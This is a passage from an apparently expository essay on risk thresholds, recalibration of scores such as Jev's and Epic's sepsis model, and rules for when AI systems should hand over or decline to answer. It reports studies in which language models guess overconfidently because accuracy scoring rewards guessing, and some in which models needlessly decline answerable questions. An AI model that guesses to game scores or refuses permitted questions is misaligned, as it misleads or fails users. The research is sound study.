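Real systems often have both faults. In September 2026 TypeSafe released Jev, a "decision model" that answers a set question about a text with probabilities instead of generating text. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used it to check Texas police reports of car crashes for 16 facts, such as whether a driver was tired, and compared its answers with 2,416 human judgments. Its probabilities averaged 4.8% when the true rate was 2.7%, and the slope was 1.63, so they were both too high and too moderate. Adding them up to estimate how many crashes involved each factor would give an overcount of about 80%. These errors wouldn't matter to someone using the probabilities only to decide which reports to read first, because they ranked the reports well.

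### Recalibrating

Recalibration replaces each score with the risk that people with that score turn out to have.

1. Collect cases with known outcomes from the place where the system will run, leaving out any that the developer used for training. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, advises checking that stored answers are correct and that they answer the same question as the model.
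2. Group the cases by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of true cases.
3. Fit a correction. If only the level is wrong, adding a constant to the log-odds is enough. Platt scaling corrects the spread as well, and isotonic regression allows any correction that keeps the scores in order, but needs more data.
4. Test the correction on cases that played no part in fitting it. If one person supplies several cases, keep them all on the same side of the split.
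5. Apply the threshold 1 / (1 + r) to the corrected probabilities.

The formula for Platt scaling is

log-odds of corrected probability = a + b × log-odds of score

Suppose the clinic's data give a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. A score of 5% has log-odds of −2.94. The correction changes this to −3.92, which is a risk of about 2%. To flag people whose real risk is 5% or more, the clinic needs a cutoff of about 9.1% on the original scores.

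The clinic could also leave the scores alone and search for the best cutoff directly. Flores and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that this amounts to recalibrating the model. But that cutoff suits only one cost ratio, whereas a clinic with corrected probabilities can change r without collecting new data.

The correction can require little labeling. In Rafe and Das's audit, Platt scaling cut the calibration error (roughly the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) from 0.0231 to 0.0069, and the labels took each human coder about 3.4 hours. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found Jev overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 88.1% and an accuracy of 79.5%. A one-number correction fitted on 50 labeled messages cut the typical calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059, and 400 labels barely improved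 on that.

Whether a correction still works on a new task depends on how similar that task is to the original. In *Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026), only 66% of the search results that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant, and a correction fitted on one collection removed much of the error on another. But *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that Jev's probabilities were close to the truth on exam questions and overconfident on diagnostic cases from the same specialty. With only 52 diagnostic cases, the size of the difference is uncertain, but fitting the correction on its own patients is still safer for a clinic.

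Rescaling cannot fix some faults. In 6.2% of Islam's messages, Jev gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero. Rafe and Das found that the lowest probability it could return was 1%, higher than the true rate of some of the things they were looking for. A clinic with r = 199 needs a threshold of 0.5%, so it would have to flag everybody if the raw scores never fell below 1%.

### The default cutoff of 0.50

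Many users of decision models never recalibrate. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, October 2026) noted that people were using the default cutoff of 0.50 without checking that it suited their task. Even with calibrated scores, that cutoff is right only when r is 1, and with uncalibrated scores it may not correspond to any judgment about harm. Husain and Saha imagine a model that scores every failure 0.40 and everything else 0.10. These scores separate the two groups perfectly, but a cutoff of 0.50 would miss every failure.

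In one test, six decision models had to identify which of 100 logs from an AI agent that helps people rent apartments contained an error, such as a failed booking. Three models could reach the test's minimum of 80% for both sensitivity and positive predictive value at some cutoff: Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions. Tuning the cutoff helped these three less than it helped two weaker models, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash. With only 100 logs, the exact order of the models could easily change on another sample.

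Larger tests also found that a good model can perform poorly at the default cutoff of 0.50. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 37 datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. When detecting planted instructions meant to hijack an AI system, Jev ranked attacks above harmless texts almost perfectly, with an AUC-ROC of 0.982, but caught only half of the attacks at the default cutoff. On a dataset of unfair terms in online contracts, choosing cutoffs on separate labeled examples raised the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75.

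The default cutoff can also distort comparisons between models. In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), a study of detecting bad practices in software automation files, the best cutoffs were 0.23 to 0.26 for Jev and 0.05 to 0.06 for OpenAI's model. Jev's lead fell from 9.01 points at the default to 3.75 once each model had its own cutoff, so more than half of the lead came from using the default.

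Tuning the cutoff doesn't always help. When Rafe and Das tuned it for each fact and tested it on new reports, the median F1 score fell by 0.01. One likely reason is that, for every fact, fewer than 3% of Jev's probabilities were between 0.3 and 0.7, so moving the cutoff within that range changed few decisions.

All four tests tuned the cutoff to maximize F1, which doesn't account for the harm each kind of mistake causes. With calibrated scores, that cutoff is half of the best F1 the model can reach. A model whose best F1 is 0.8 gets a cutoff of 0.40, which implies an r of 1.5, and one whose best F1 is 0.4 gets a cutoff of 0.20, which implies an r of 4. As with AUC-ROC, the weight on each mistake depends on the model instead of the harms, so someone who knows r should recalibrate the scores and set the cutoff to 1 / (1 + r).

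### When the disease becomes rarer

A threshold can also go out of date while the system works as before. Suppose the clinic starts inviting a healthier population, and prevalence falls from 2% to 0.5% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Of 10,000 people, 50 are now sick and 9,950 are healthy.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people found | 45 | 35 |
| Sick people missed | 5 | 15 |
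| False alarms | 995 | 199 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.3% | 15.0% |
| Total cost at r = 50, in false alarms | 1,245 | 949 |

Setting A now costs 5r + 995 and setting B costs 15r + 199, so A is better only when r is above 79.6, up from 19.6 before. At r = 50, the clinic should therefore switch from A to B, even though a miss is as bad as it was before. Setting A still finds 20 percentage points more of the sick people, but that is now 10 people instead of 40, and it produces 796 more false alarms than B.

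For these two settings, the crossover at any prevalence is

r = 0.4 × (healthy people / sick people)

At r = 50, the two settings are equally good when there are 125 healthy people for each sick one, a prevalence of about 0.8%.

The probability threshold is still 1/51, or about 2%, but a given score now represents a lower risk. To update an old probability, multiply its odds by

(new odds of disease in the population) / (old odds of disease in the population)

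Here that is (1/199) / (1/49), or about 0.25. A scan that used to mean a 5% risk now means a risk of about 1.3%. To keep flagging people at a real risk of 2%, the clinic has to raise the cutoff on the old scores to about 7.5%. If it leaves the cutoff at 2%, it will flag people whose real risk is about 0.5%, as if a miss were as bad as 203 false alarms.

This correction assumes that scans of sick people look the same as before, and that scans of healthy people do too. Flores and colleagues consider that reasonable for many diagnoses, where the disease causes the features the system uses. It is less reasonable for forecasts. If a model predicts heart attacks from age and blood pressure, and the clinic starts inviting younger people, the model already gives them lower risks, so correcting for the lower prevalence as well would count their youth twice.

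### Planning for a prevalence nobody knows

A hospital often has to choose a system before it knows how common the disease will be among its patients. Flores and colleagues' method for making this choice, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, starts by reweighting the test cases to match a different prevalence. To see how its system would perform at 0.5% prevalence, the clinic can count each sick person in its existing records as 0.25 of a person and each healthy one as 1.015. Setting A's 20 misses then become 5 and its 980 false alarms become 995, matching the table.

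While reweighting handles one known prevalence, the adjusted log score averages the harm of decisions over a range of plausible prevalences and takes the costs of the two mistakes into account. The bounded Brier score likewise averages harm over plausible conditions only.

Suppose r is 50 and prevalence at the clinic is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%. Setting A then does less harm on average, by the equivalent of about 460 false alarms per 10,000 people, although setting B is better at the lowest prevalences. If the clinic must sign a contract for one fixed setting, it should choose A. If it can change the setting later, it should measure prevalence instead of relying on this average.

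Flores and colleagues also point out that scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. A single threshold only requires that people who score above it have a real risk above it and people who score below it have a real risk below it. If prevalence could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the clinic's cutoff on the old scores could be anywhere from 2% to 7.5%, so the clinic should focus on calibrating scores in that range.

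### The Epic sepsis model

A risk score can perform much worse at a new site, as hospitals have learned from software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUC-ROC values elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

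In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. For each system, the researchers looked for the score, from 0 to 100, at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

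| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cutoff for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version was better than the first everywhere. At the same sensitivity, the first version's positive predictive value was only 7% to 14%. But a cutoff that works in one hospital may fail in another. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Prevalence alone doesn't explain the differences, because Oregon had the most sepsis but needed a cutoff twice as high as Michigan's. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better with infections patients already have when they arrive than with those they develop in the hospital.

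The real sensitivity may be lower than 60%. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would reduce the sensitivity to about 42%. The study's definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and tests for infection, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would not count as a miss.

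The number of false alarms depends on how the hospital counts them. Over a whole hospital stay, staff at the four systems would handle 4 to 8 alerts for each correct one, but 21 to 35 if an alert has to predict sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital that sets r by thinking about wrongly flagged patients shouldn't apply it to a count of alerts, because the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts.

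### New equipment

An upgrade to other equipment can also shift an AI system's operating point. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues found this when they ran a commercial AI system on three years of past mammograms from a UK screening program (*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, 2023). At the preset threshold, the AI would have recalled 48.3% of the women for further tests, compared with the program's actual 5.0%. A threshold fitted to local data lowered the AI's rate to 13.0%.

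The rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. The AI had not changed and there was no sign of a sudden rise in cancer, but the AI gave higher scores to images produced by the new software. The researchers needed a separate threshold for each software version. Because they used old images, no woman was recalled unnecessarily. A screening program already relying on the AI might have discovered the problem when its waiting list grew.

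### What to log and when to revise

To notice such changes, the clinic should record every person's score, flagged or not, along with the date, the cutoff, and the versions of the model, scanner and scanner software. It should also record what the examination found and whether staff acted on the flag, since alert fatigue can make a good threshold ineffective.

Two figures, the share of people flagged and the share of flags that are correct, are available almost at once and are most useful together. Under setting A, the clinic normally flags 1,160 people per 10,000, and about 16% of those flags are correct. If prevalence falls to 0.5%, it will flag 1,040, and 4% will be correct. If a scanner upgrade triples the false alarms, it will flag 3,120, and 6% will be correct. The share of correct flags drops sharply in both cases, but only the upgrade changes the number of flags much.

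The clinic can't reliably detect a loss of sensitivity from either figure. If setting A's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the clinic would flag 1,100 people and 11% of the flags would be correct. If prevalence fell to 1.3% instead, both figures would be almost the same. The clinic can distinguish the dangerous loss of sensitivity from the welcome fall in prevalence only by looking for sick people among those it didn't flag.

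**Estimating misses.** Checking a random sample of unflagged people is simple but inefficient, because so few of them are sick. Setting B leaves 9,664 people unflagged, including 60 who are sick, so 648 random checks would find about four. The clinic can find more by checking a larger share of the people who scored just below the cutoff. Of the 824 people between the two settings' cutoffs, 40 are sick, and of the 8,840 below both, 20 are. The clinic could check one in four of the first group and one in twenty of the second, which also takes 648 checks but finds about 11 sick people. To estimate the total number of misses, it multiplies the number found in the first group by 4 and the number found in the second by 20, then adds the results. If it finds 10 and 1, it estimates 60 misses and a sensitivity of 70%. Rafe and Das used the same principle, sampling reports unevenly and weighting the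 results to represent the whole collection.

The estimate is still rough. Each person found in the low-scoring group counts as 20, so finding none there would move the estimated sensitivity to 78%, and finding three would move it to 58%. The checks can also harm patients, because an examination that finds nothing does the same harm as a false alarm. The clinic could have a second radiologist reread the scans first, or match its records against later diagnoses. Matching requires no extra examinations, but it can take years and misses cases that nobody diagnoses.

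The clinic can work out in advance how large a change would alter its decision. At r = 50, it should switch from A to B when prevalence falls below 0.8%, the point at which about 6.7% of A's flags are correct. In a batch of 300 flags, it normally expects about 46 correct ones. If it finds fewer than 20, and neither the number of flags nor the estimated sensitivity has changed much, it should probably switch.

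The clinic should check the threshold after a new scanner, a software update, a new version of the model, or a change in who gets invited, without waiting for the figures to change. Before relying on a new version of the model, it should run the old and new versions on the same scans. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study kept the first sepsis model running silently after they switched, which let them compare the two on the same patients. If a better treatment or a safer follow-up examination becomes available, the clinic needs a new value of r because the harms have changed.

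Revising the cutoff on too few true cases is also a mistake. For two of the facts in Rafe and Das's audit, a new cutoff appeared to raise the F1 score by as much as 0.42, but each fact had only five true cases, and they concluded that the cutoff was fitted to noise. They treated any cutoff based on fewer than 20 true cases as unstable. At a prevalence of 0.5%, setting A would have to screen about 4,400 people to find that many. Until then, the clinic can use the odds formula to correct its scores for the new prevalence without fitting a new cutoff.

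## Letting the system hand over a case or decline to answer

So far, the clinic's system has had to either flag each person or leave them alone, even when the score is close to the threshold and either choice could easily be wrong. A third option is to abstain, which means handing the case to someone else or, if the system's job is to answer questions, declining to answer. C. K. Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and the resulting reject rule treats abstention as one more action with its own cost.

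### The reject rule

Suppose a radiologist can reread a scan, and each rereading costs as much as h false alarms. Suppose also, for now, that the radiologist is always right. For a person with probability p of disease, the expected costs, measured in false alarms, are

flag: 1 − p

leave alone: p × r

hand over: h

Handing over is cheapest when p is above h/r and below 1 − h. At r = 19, that gives these cutoffs:

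| Cost of a rereading (h) | Leave alone below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 5% |

The system should hand over more cases when rereading costs less. At h = 0.95, the two cutoffs meet at 5%, the threshold the clinic would use without a radiologist. If h is any higher, no case is worth handing over. Doctors who can order a test before treating also have two thresholds, and the radiologist's rereading corresponds to that test.

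Radiologists make mistakes too. If they catch 90% of the sick people handed to them and correctly clear 95% of the healthy ones, handing over costs h + 0.1 × p × r + 0.05 × (1 − p). With h = 0.2, the range of p in which handing over is the best choice shrinks from 1.1%–80% to about 1.5%–26%. Above 26%, the cost of the rereading plus the expected cost of wrongly clearing a sick person exceeds the expected cost of the false alarms that the rereading would prevent.

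### The rule for answering questions

A system that answers questions faces a simpler version of this choice. Suppose a right answer is worth +1, a wrong one −L, and declining 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of giving it is p − (1 − p) × L. This is at least zero, and so at least as good as declining, when

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, L is 1 and the system should answer when it is at least 50% sure. The required confidence rises to 75% for L = 3, 90% for L = 9 and 95% for L = 20. This is the earlier two-option threshold with r = 1/L, where a wrong answer is the false alarm and a withheld right answer is the miss.

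Declining isn't always free, because someone who needed the answer has to look for it elsewhere. If a needless refusal costs C, the system should answer when p − (1 − p) × L is at least −C, or

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With L = 20 and C = 2, the threshold for answering drops from 95% to 86%. If C is as large as L, the system should always answer, since a wrong answer is then no worse than no answer.

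*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives this second rule for questions that have an answer. Some don't, because they rest on a false premise or leave out something essential, and refusing those earns +1 in the paper's scoring. Even a small chance that a question has no answer therefore makes declining a much better choice. With L = 20 and C = 2, if that chance is 10%, the system should answer only if it is at least 97% sure of being right if an answer exists. If the chance that no answer exists is above one in eight, the system should always decline.

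### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models implicitly set L = 0. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal, so the bar for answering is zero and any guess is worth making. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence, because developers choose models, data and training methods by scores that favor guessing. Of the ten evaluations it examines from popular leaderboards, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

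Their comparison of two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, shows that the model with higher accuracy can also make far more errors. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. With L = 1, o4-mini would lose a net 56 points or so per 100 questions, and GPT-5-mini about 5.

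Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the question itself includes the scoring rule. If a cautious model is told that only right answers count, it can guess when unsure, so its caution on other questions doesn't lower its score. Under that instruction, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

They then tested whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. Four models took the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without this check. The first column below gives plain accuracy when the questions didn't mention scoring, and the other two give scores when the questions stated the scoring rule.

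| Score without check → with check | No rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check raised every score when the rule was stated, but it lowered every model's accuracy when no rule was stated, so a developer who cared about leaderboards would have dropped it. The small gains in the middle column are partly due to the design, because at L = 0 the check picked the better of the two answers and never declined.

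The check also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. Without it, all four models had negative scores at both penalties, so each would have done better by never answering. The answers to the ordinary questions give a rough idea of the losses. Gemini 3 Pro got about 71% of them right and 28% wrong, which works out to −0.13 per question at a penalty of 3 and −1.8 at a penalty of 9. GPT-5's scores work out to about −0.8 and −3.5.

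The arithmetic is sound, although blaming the tests is convenient for a team mostly from OpenAI. A harder objection, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that users rarely state a penalty. An open rubric can show whether a model adjusts to stated stakes, but not whether it can work out the stakes of an ordinary question.

A model that guesses readily can still give few wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and answers 60% of the rest wrongly instead of declining, while another gets 40 right and answers only 10% of the rest wrongly. Both give 6 wrong answers. Anyone choosing between models needs the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, along with a value for L.

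### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

A model may keep guessing even when an open rubric removes the reward for it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test called RiskEval to check this. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In the prompt, they stated a penalty for wrong answers, from 0 to 100, and allowed the model to decline. In some runs they also asked for a confidence level.

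At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models kept answering almost everything. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, and explicitly telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The team then decided for the models whether to answer, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was below L / (1 + L). On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. The scores below are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that always declines gets 0.

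| | Model decides | Rule applied from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (with reasoning) | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The gains are large, but all ten models still scored below zero, so even with the rule they did worse than a model that never answers. The likely reason is overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 85% with a calibration error of 0.73, so many of its wrong answers would have passed even a high confidence threshold. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. On the hardest questions, however, that information was also poor.

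This seems to contradict the SimpleQA experiment, in which Kalai and colleagues found that models declined more often as the stakes rose in all cases but one. The choice of models could explain the difference, since Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models and RiskEval used mostly smaller or cheaper ones. The prompts could also explain it. The SimpleQA prompt offered a reward for declining, such as 75% of the credit for a right answer, in which case a model should answer if it is more than 75% sure. RiskEval stated a penalty, which the model had to convert into a confidence level itself. But the prompts probably aren't the main cause, because a small side test with penalties on SimpleQA gave similar results.

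The kind of question may matter more. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions when no penalty was mentioned. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, only about a quarter of its decisions to answer or decline were the right ones given its stated confidence. Perhaps a model can detect a missing fact more easily than an error in a long chain of reasoning.

A third experiment also suggests that the choice of questions matters. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li gave eleven models, including the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, problems in school mathematics, medicine and graduate science. When told the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100, the models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time.

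The studies also measured different things. Kalai and colleagues found that models responded somewhat to the stakes at penalties of 3 and 9, but not enough. The studies therefore conflict only on whether a stated penalty has any effect. All three agree that models answer far too often when mistakes are heavily penalized. Newer models may do better, but a hospital or company shouldn't assume that a warning in the prompt will make a model careful. It should test the model on its own questions, recalibrate the confidence scores, and apply the rule in separate software.

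Recalibration has to come before applying a confidence threshold. Suppose a model claims 95% confidence on answers that are right 60% of the time. At L = 9 the threshold is 90%, so the model gives all of these answers and loses an average of 3 points on each.

### Training a model to decline

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried putting the penalty into training. Developers commonly train models on problems with checkable answers and reward only the right ones, which encourages guessing just as an accuracy score does. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer.

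They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles. With no penalty for wrong answers, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined. With penalties of 1 to 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These versions declined roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart. With a penalty of 20, the model declined everything.

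The effect was weaker but still clear on harder competition mathematics, with a somewhat larger model. Scoring three of the trained versions at different values of L gives these results, in points per 100 problems:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with no penalty | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| Trained with a penalty of 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 | 88 | 81 | 25 |
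| Trained with a penalty of 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each version does best at the penalty it trained on. The most cautious version gives about 9 fewer wrong answers than the first, but also about 26 fewer right ones, or about three for each mistake avoided. That is worthwhile only if one wrong answer does more harm than three right answers do good, which is probably true for a nurse checking a dose and probably not for a student checking homework.

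A drawback is that each penalty needs its own model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single model with the penalty stated in each prompt. The rate at which it declined to answer rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

Separate models can be chained, though, so that the most cautious tries each problem first and any problem it declines goes to a bolder one, until some model answers. On the mathematics problems, a chain of five models got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem. Without the fifth model, which had trained with no penalty, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong and left 4.6% unanswered. The fifth model added about 1.4 right answers and 3.1 wrong ones per 100 problems, so its guesses are worth having only if L is below about 0.46. For most serious uses,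 the problems that the first four models decline should go to a person.

A more recent study had less success with this kind of training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches using Qwen3-14B on factual questions. One used penalties to train the model itself to answer or decline. The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate "selector" to estimate whether each answer was right, so that software could withhold the doubtful ones.

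Twelve training runs with the first approach produced no consistent gains, but the selector did better. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it answered 30.9% of questions with a 14.5% error rate among those answers. A simpler filter that used the original model's recalibrated confidence answered 20.2% with a 23.0% error rate. These figures are averages over required confidence levels of 65% and 85%. Per 1,000 questions, the selector gave about 109 more right answers than the filter, and each gave roughly 45 wrong ones.

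On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but did worse than declining everything. The team had trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and didn't adjust it for the new questions. Like a screening system, a selector needs to be calibrated for the setting where it will be used.

These results don't refute Reinforced Hesitation. Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions per run, using a single small machine, while the logic puzzle experiment used 80,000 puzzles. Recalling facts also differs from solving puzzles. With a limited budget, a separate selector is probably the better first choice. The selector also estimates a probability, so its operator can change L without retraining.

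### When some wrong answers cost more than others

These experiments all use one penalty for every question in a run, although a wrong drug dose is much worse than a wrong date in a pub quiz. UtilityBench gives each question its own L. It contains 15,000 questions, half of which have no answer.

To set L, the penalty for a wrong answer, Lei and colleagues gave AI judges four questions at a time. The judges imagined an ordinary adult relying on a wrong answer to each, then picked the questions where this would do the most and the least harm. Two models judged each group of four, and others joined when those two disagreed. A statistical model turned these choices into a single scale from 0.07 to about 105, on which the median question has an L of 2. A question about treating hand tremors has an L of 14.6, and one about the body symmetry of an obscure species has an L of 0.9. The penalty for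 a needless refusal is 2 for every question.

Lei and colleagues scored 20 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, at 0.823. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most right answers but scored 0.730.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **7,500 questions with an answer** | | |
| Right | 5,623 | 4,629 |
| Wrong | 1,676 | 1,169 |
| Declined | 201 | 1,702 |
| **7,500 questions without an answer** | | |
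| Declined | 4,683 | 6,891 |
| Answered anyway | 2,817 | 609 |

Sol gave about 1,000 more right answers than Gemini, but it also answered about 2,200 more questions that had no answer. One of these describes a woman whose hands shake and asks for the best of four drugs, without giving a diagnosis. Sol chose propranolol, a common treatment for one type of tremor, and Gemini declined. But Gemini's caution also led it to decline questions that had answers, such as when evidence counts as hearsay, a standard legal definition that Sol gave correctly.

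Gemini's lead hardly depends on some mistakes costing more than others. If every mistake had the same cost, Gemini would still have the higher average utility whenever L was above about 0.7. The cost of a needless refusal matters more. If every mistake cost 5.1, the average cost on UtilityBench, Sol would have the higher average utility once a needless refusal cost about 10. A help desk with nobody to take over declined questions might well prefer Sol.

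More reasoning effort doesn't solve the problem. When Lei and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 61% to 77%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 79% to 63%. Its overall score rose only slightly. The three other models they tested this way showed the same trade-off, and the overall scores of two of them fell.

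Telling the models to answer only when they had enough information and confidence raised the scores of all four tested. Asking them to weigh the consequences of a mistake first worked better than this plain instruction for one model and worse for three. As in RiskEval, most of the models were poor at using the size of a harm to decide whether to answer.

The costs are the weakest part of UtilityBench. Lei and colleagues asked 25 graduate students to make the same kind of comparison on 1,500 questions, and the students' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with that of the AI judges. This is reasonable agreement about which mistakes are worse. But the threshold depends on how much worse a mistake is than a refusal and how it compares with the value of a right answer, and the correlation doesn't measure either.

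Lei and colleagues set the median cost at 2 because studies of money gambles suggest that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. That is a weak basis for setting the cost of medical errors. If the tremor question had an answer, its bar would be 81%. Halving all the values of L would lower the bar to 64%, and doubling them would raise it to 90%, but neither would change the ranking. Setting both the median cost and the cost of a needless refusal at 2 also means, oddly, that for half of the questions a wrong answer costs no more than a refusal, so a model that knew such a question had an answer should always guess.

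Several of the AI judges were also among the models tested. They rated only the questions, so they couldn't directly favor their own answers, but models from the same family may overlook the same harms. The students weren't doctors or lawyers, and nobody asked the people who would bear the harm. AI judges are a practical way to sort thousands of questions into rough levels of risk. But a hospital deciding how sure a system must be before it recommends a drug should get L from its own clinicians and patients.

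### Handing cases to clinicians

When a system declines to answer, a person usually has to do the work. The Swedish mammography trial that Gommers and colleagues report used a limited handover, in which the AI assigned each scan to one or two readers and never cleared a woman on its own. The trial's higher sensitivity can't be attributed to the sorting alone, because the AI also helped readers spot cancers. But each scan assigned to one reader saved a second reading. If one scan in ten went to two readers, for example, 10,000 scans would need 11,000 readings instead of 20,000.

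Handover adds work for people when the system would otherwise decide alone. Suppose the screening clinic flags the 336 people above setting B's cutoff, does not flag the 8,840 below setting A's cutoff, and sends the 824 in between to a radiologist. A radiologist with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find 36 of the 40 sick people in that middle group and raise about 39 false alarms.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Handover |
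|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people missed | 20 | 60 | 24 |
| False alarms | 980 | 196 | 235 |
| Extra readings | 0 | 0 | 824 |
| Total cost at r = 9, before extra readings | 1,160 | 736 | 451 |
| Total cost at r = 50, before extra readings | 1,980 | 3,196 | 1,435 |

Handover misses nearly as few people as setting A and raises nearly as few false alarms as setting B. At r = 9, it is the best of the three if each extra reading costs less than about 0.35 times as much as a false alarm. At r = 50, the limit is about 0.66 times. An extra reading probably costs less than either limit, since it uses the existing scan and doesn't involve the patient.

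This assumes that the radiologist does as well on these scans as on any others, which is doubtful. The system hands over the scans that are hard for it, and many of them may be hard for people too. Only about one in 20 of these scans comes from a sick person, so a tired reader could easily start clearing everyone, much as doctors dismiss alerts. At r = 50, if the radiologist's sensitivity on these scans fell below about 63%, the clinic would do better with setting A, even if the extra readings cost nothing.

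The clinic should therefore measure its radiologists' accuracy on the handed-over scans separately, and count the hours they spend reading them. If the radiologists can't keep up, the clinic should narrow the range of scores for which scans are handed over, before the radiologists start reading carelessly.

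## Fixed limits on one kind of mistake, and how they tighten as stakes rise

The methods described so far trade one kind of mistake for the other at an agreed rate. A fixed limit, such as requiring a clinic to find at least 90% of cancers, forbids that trade even if relaxing the limit would prevent many mistakes of the other kind.

### When a cost ratio is the wrong tool

A cost ratio works best when mistakes are frequent and each does limited harm. The screening clinic can count its misses and false alarms every year, see how they affected people, and revise r. If a single mistake could kill thousands of people, revising r afterward would come too late to prevent those deaths.

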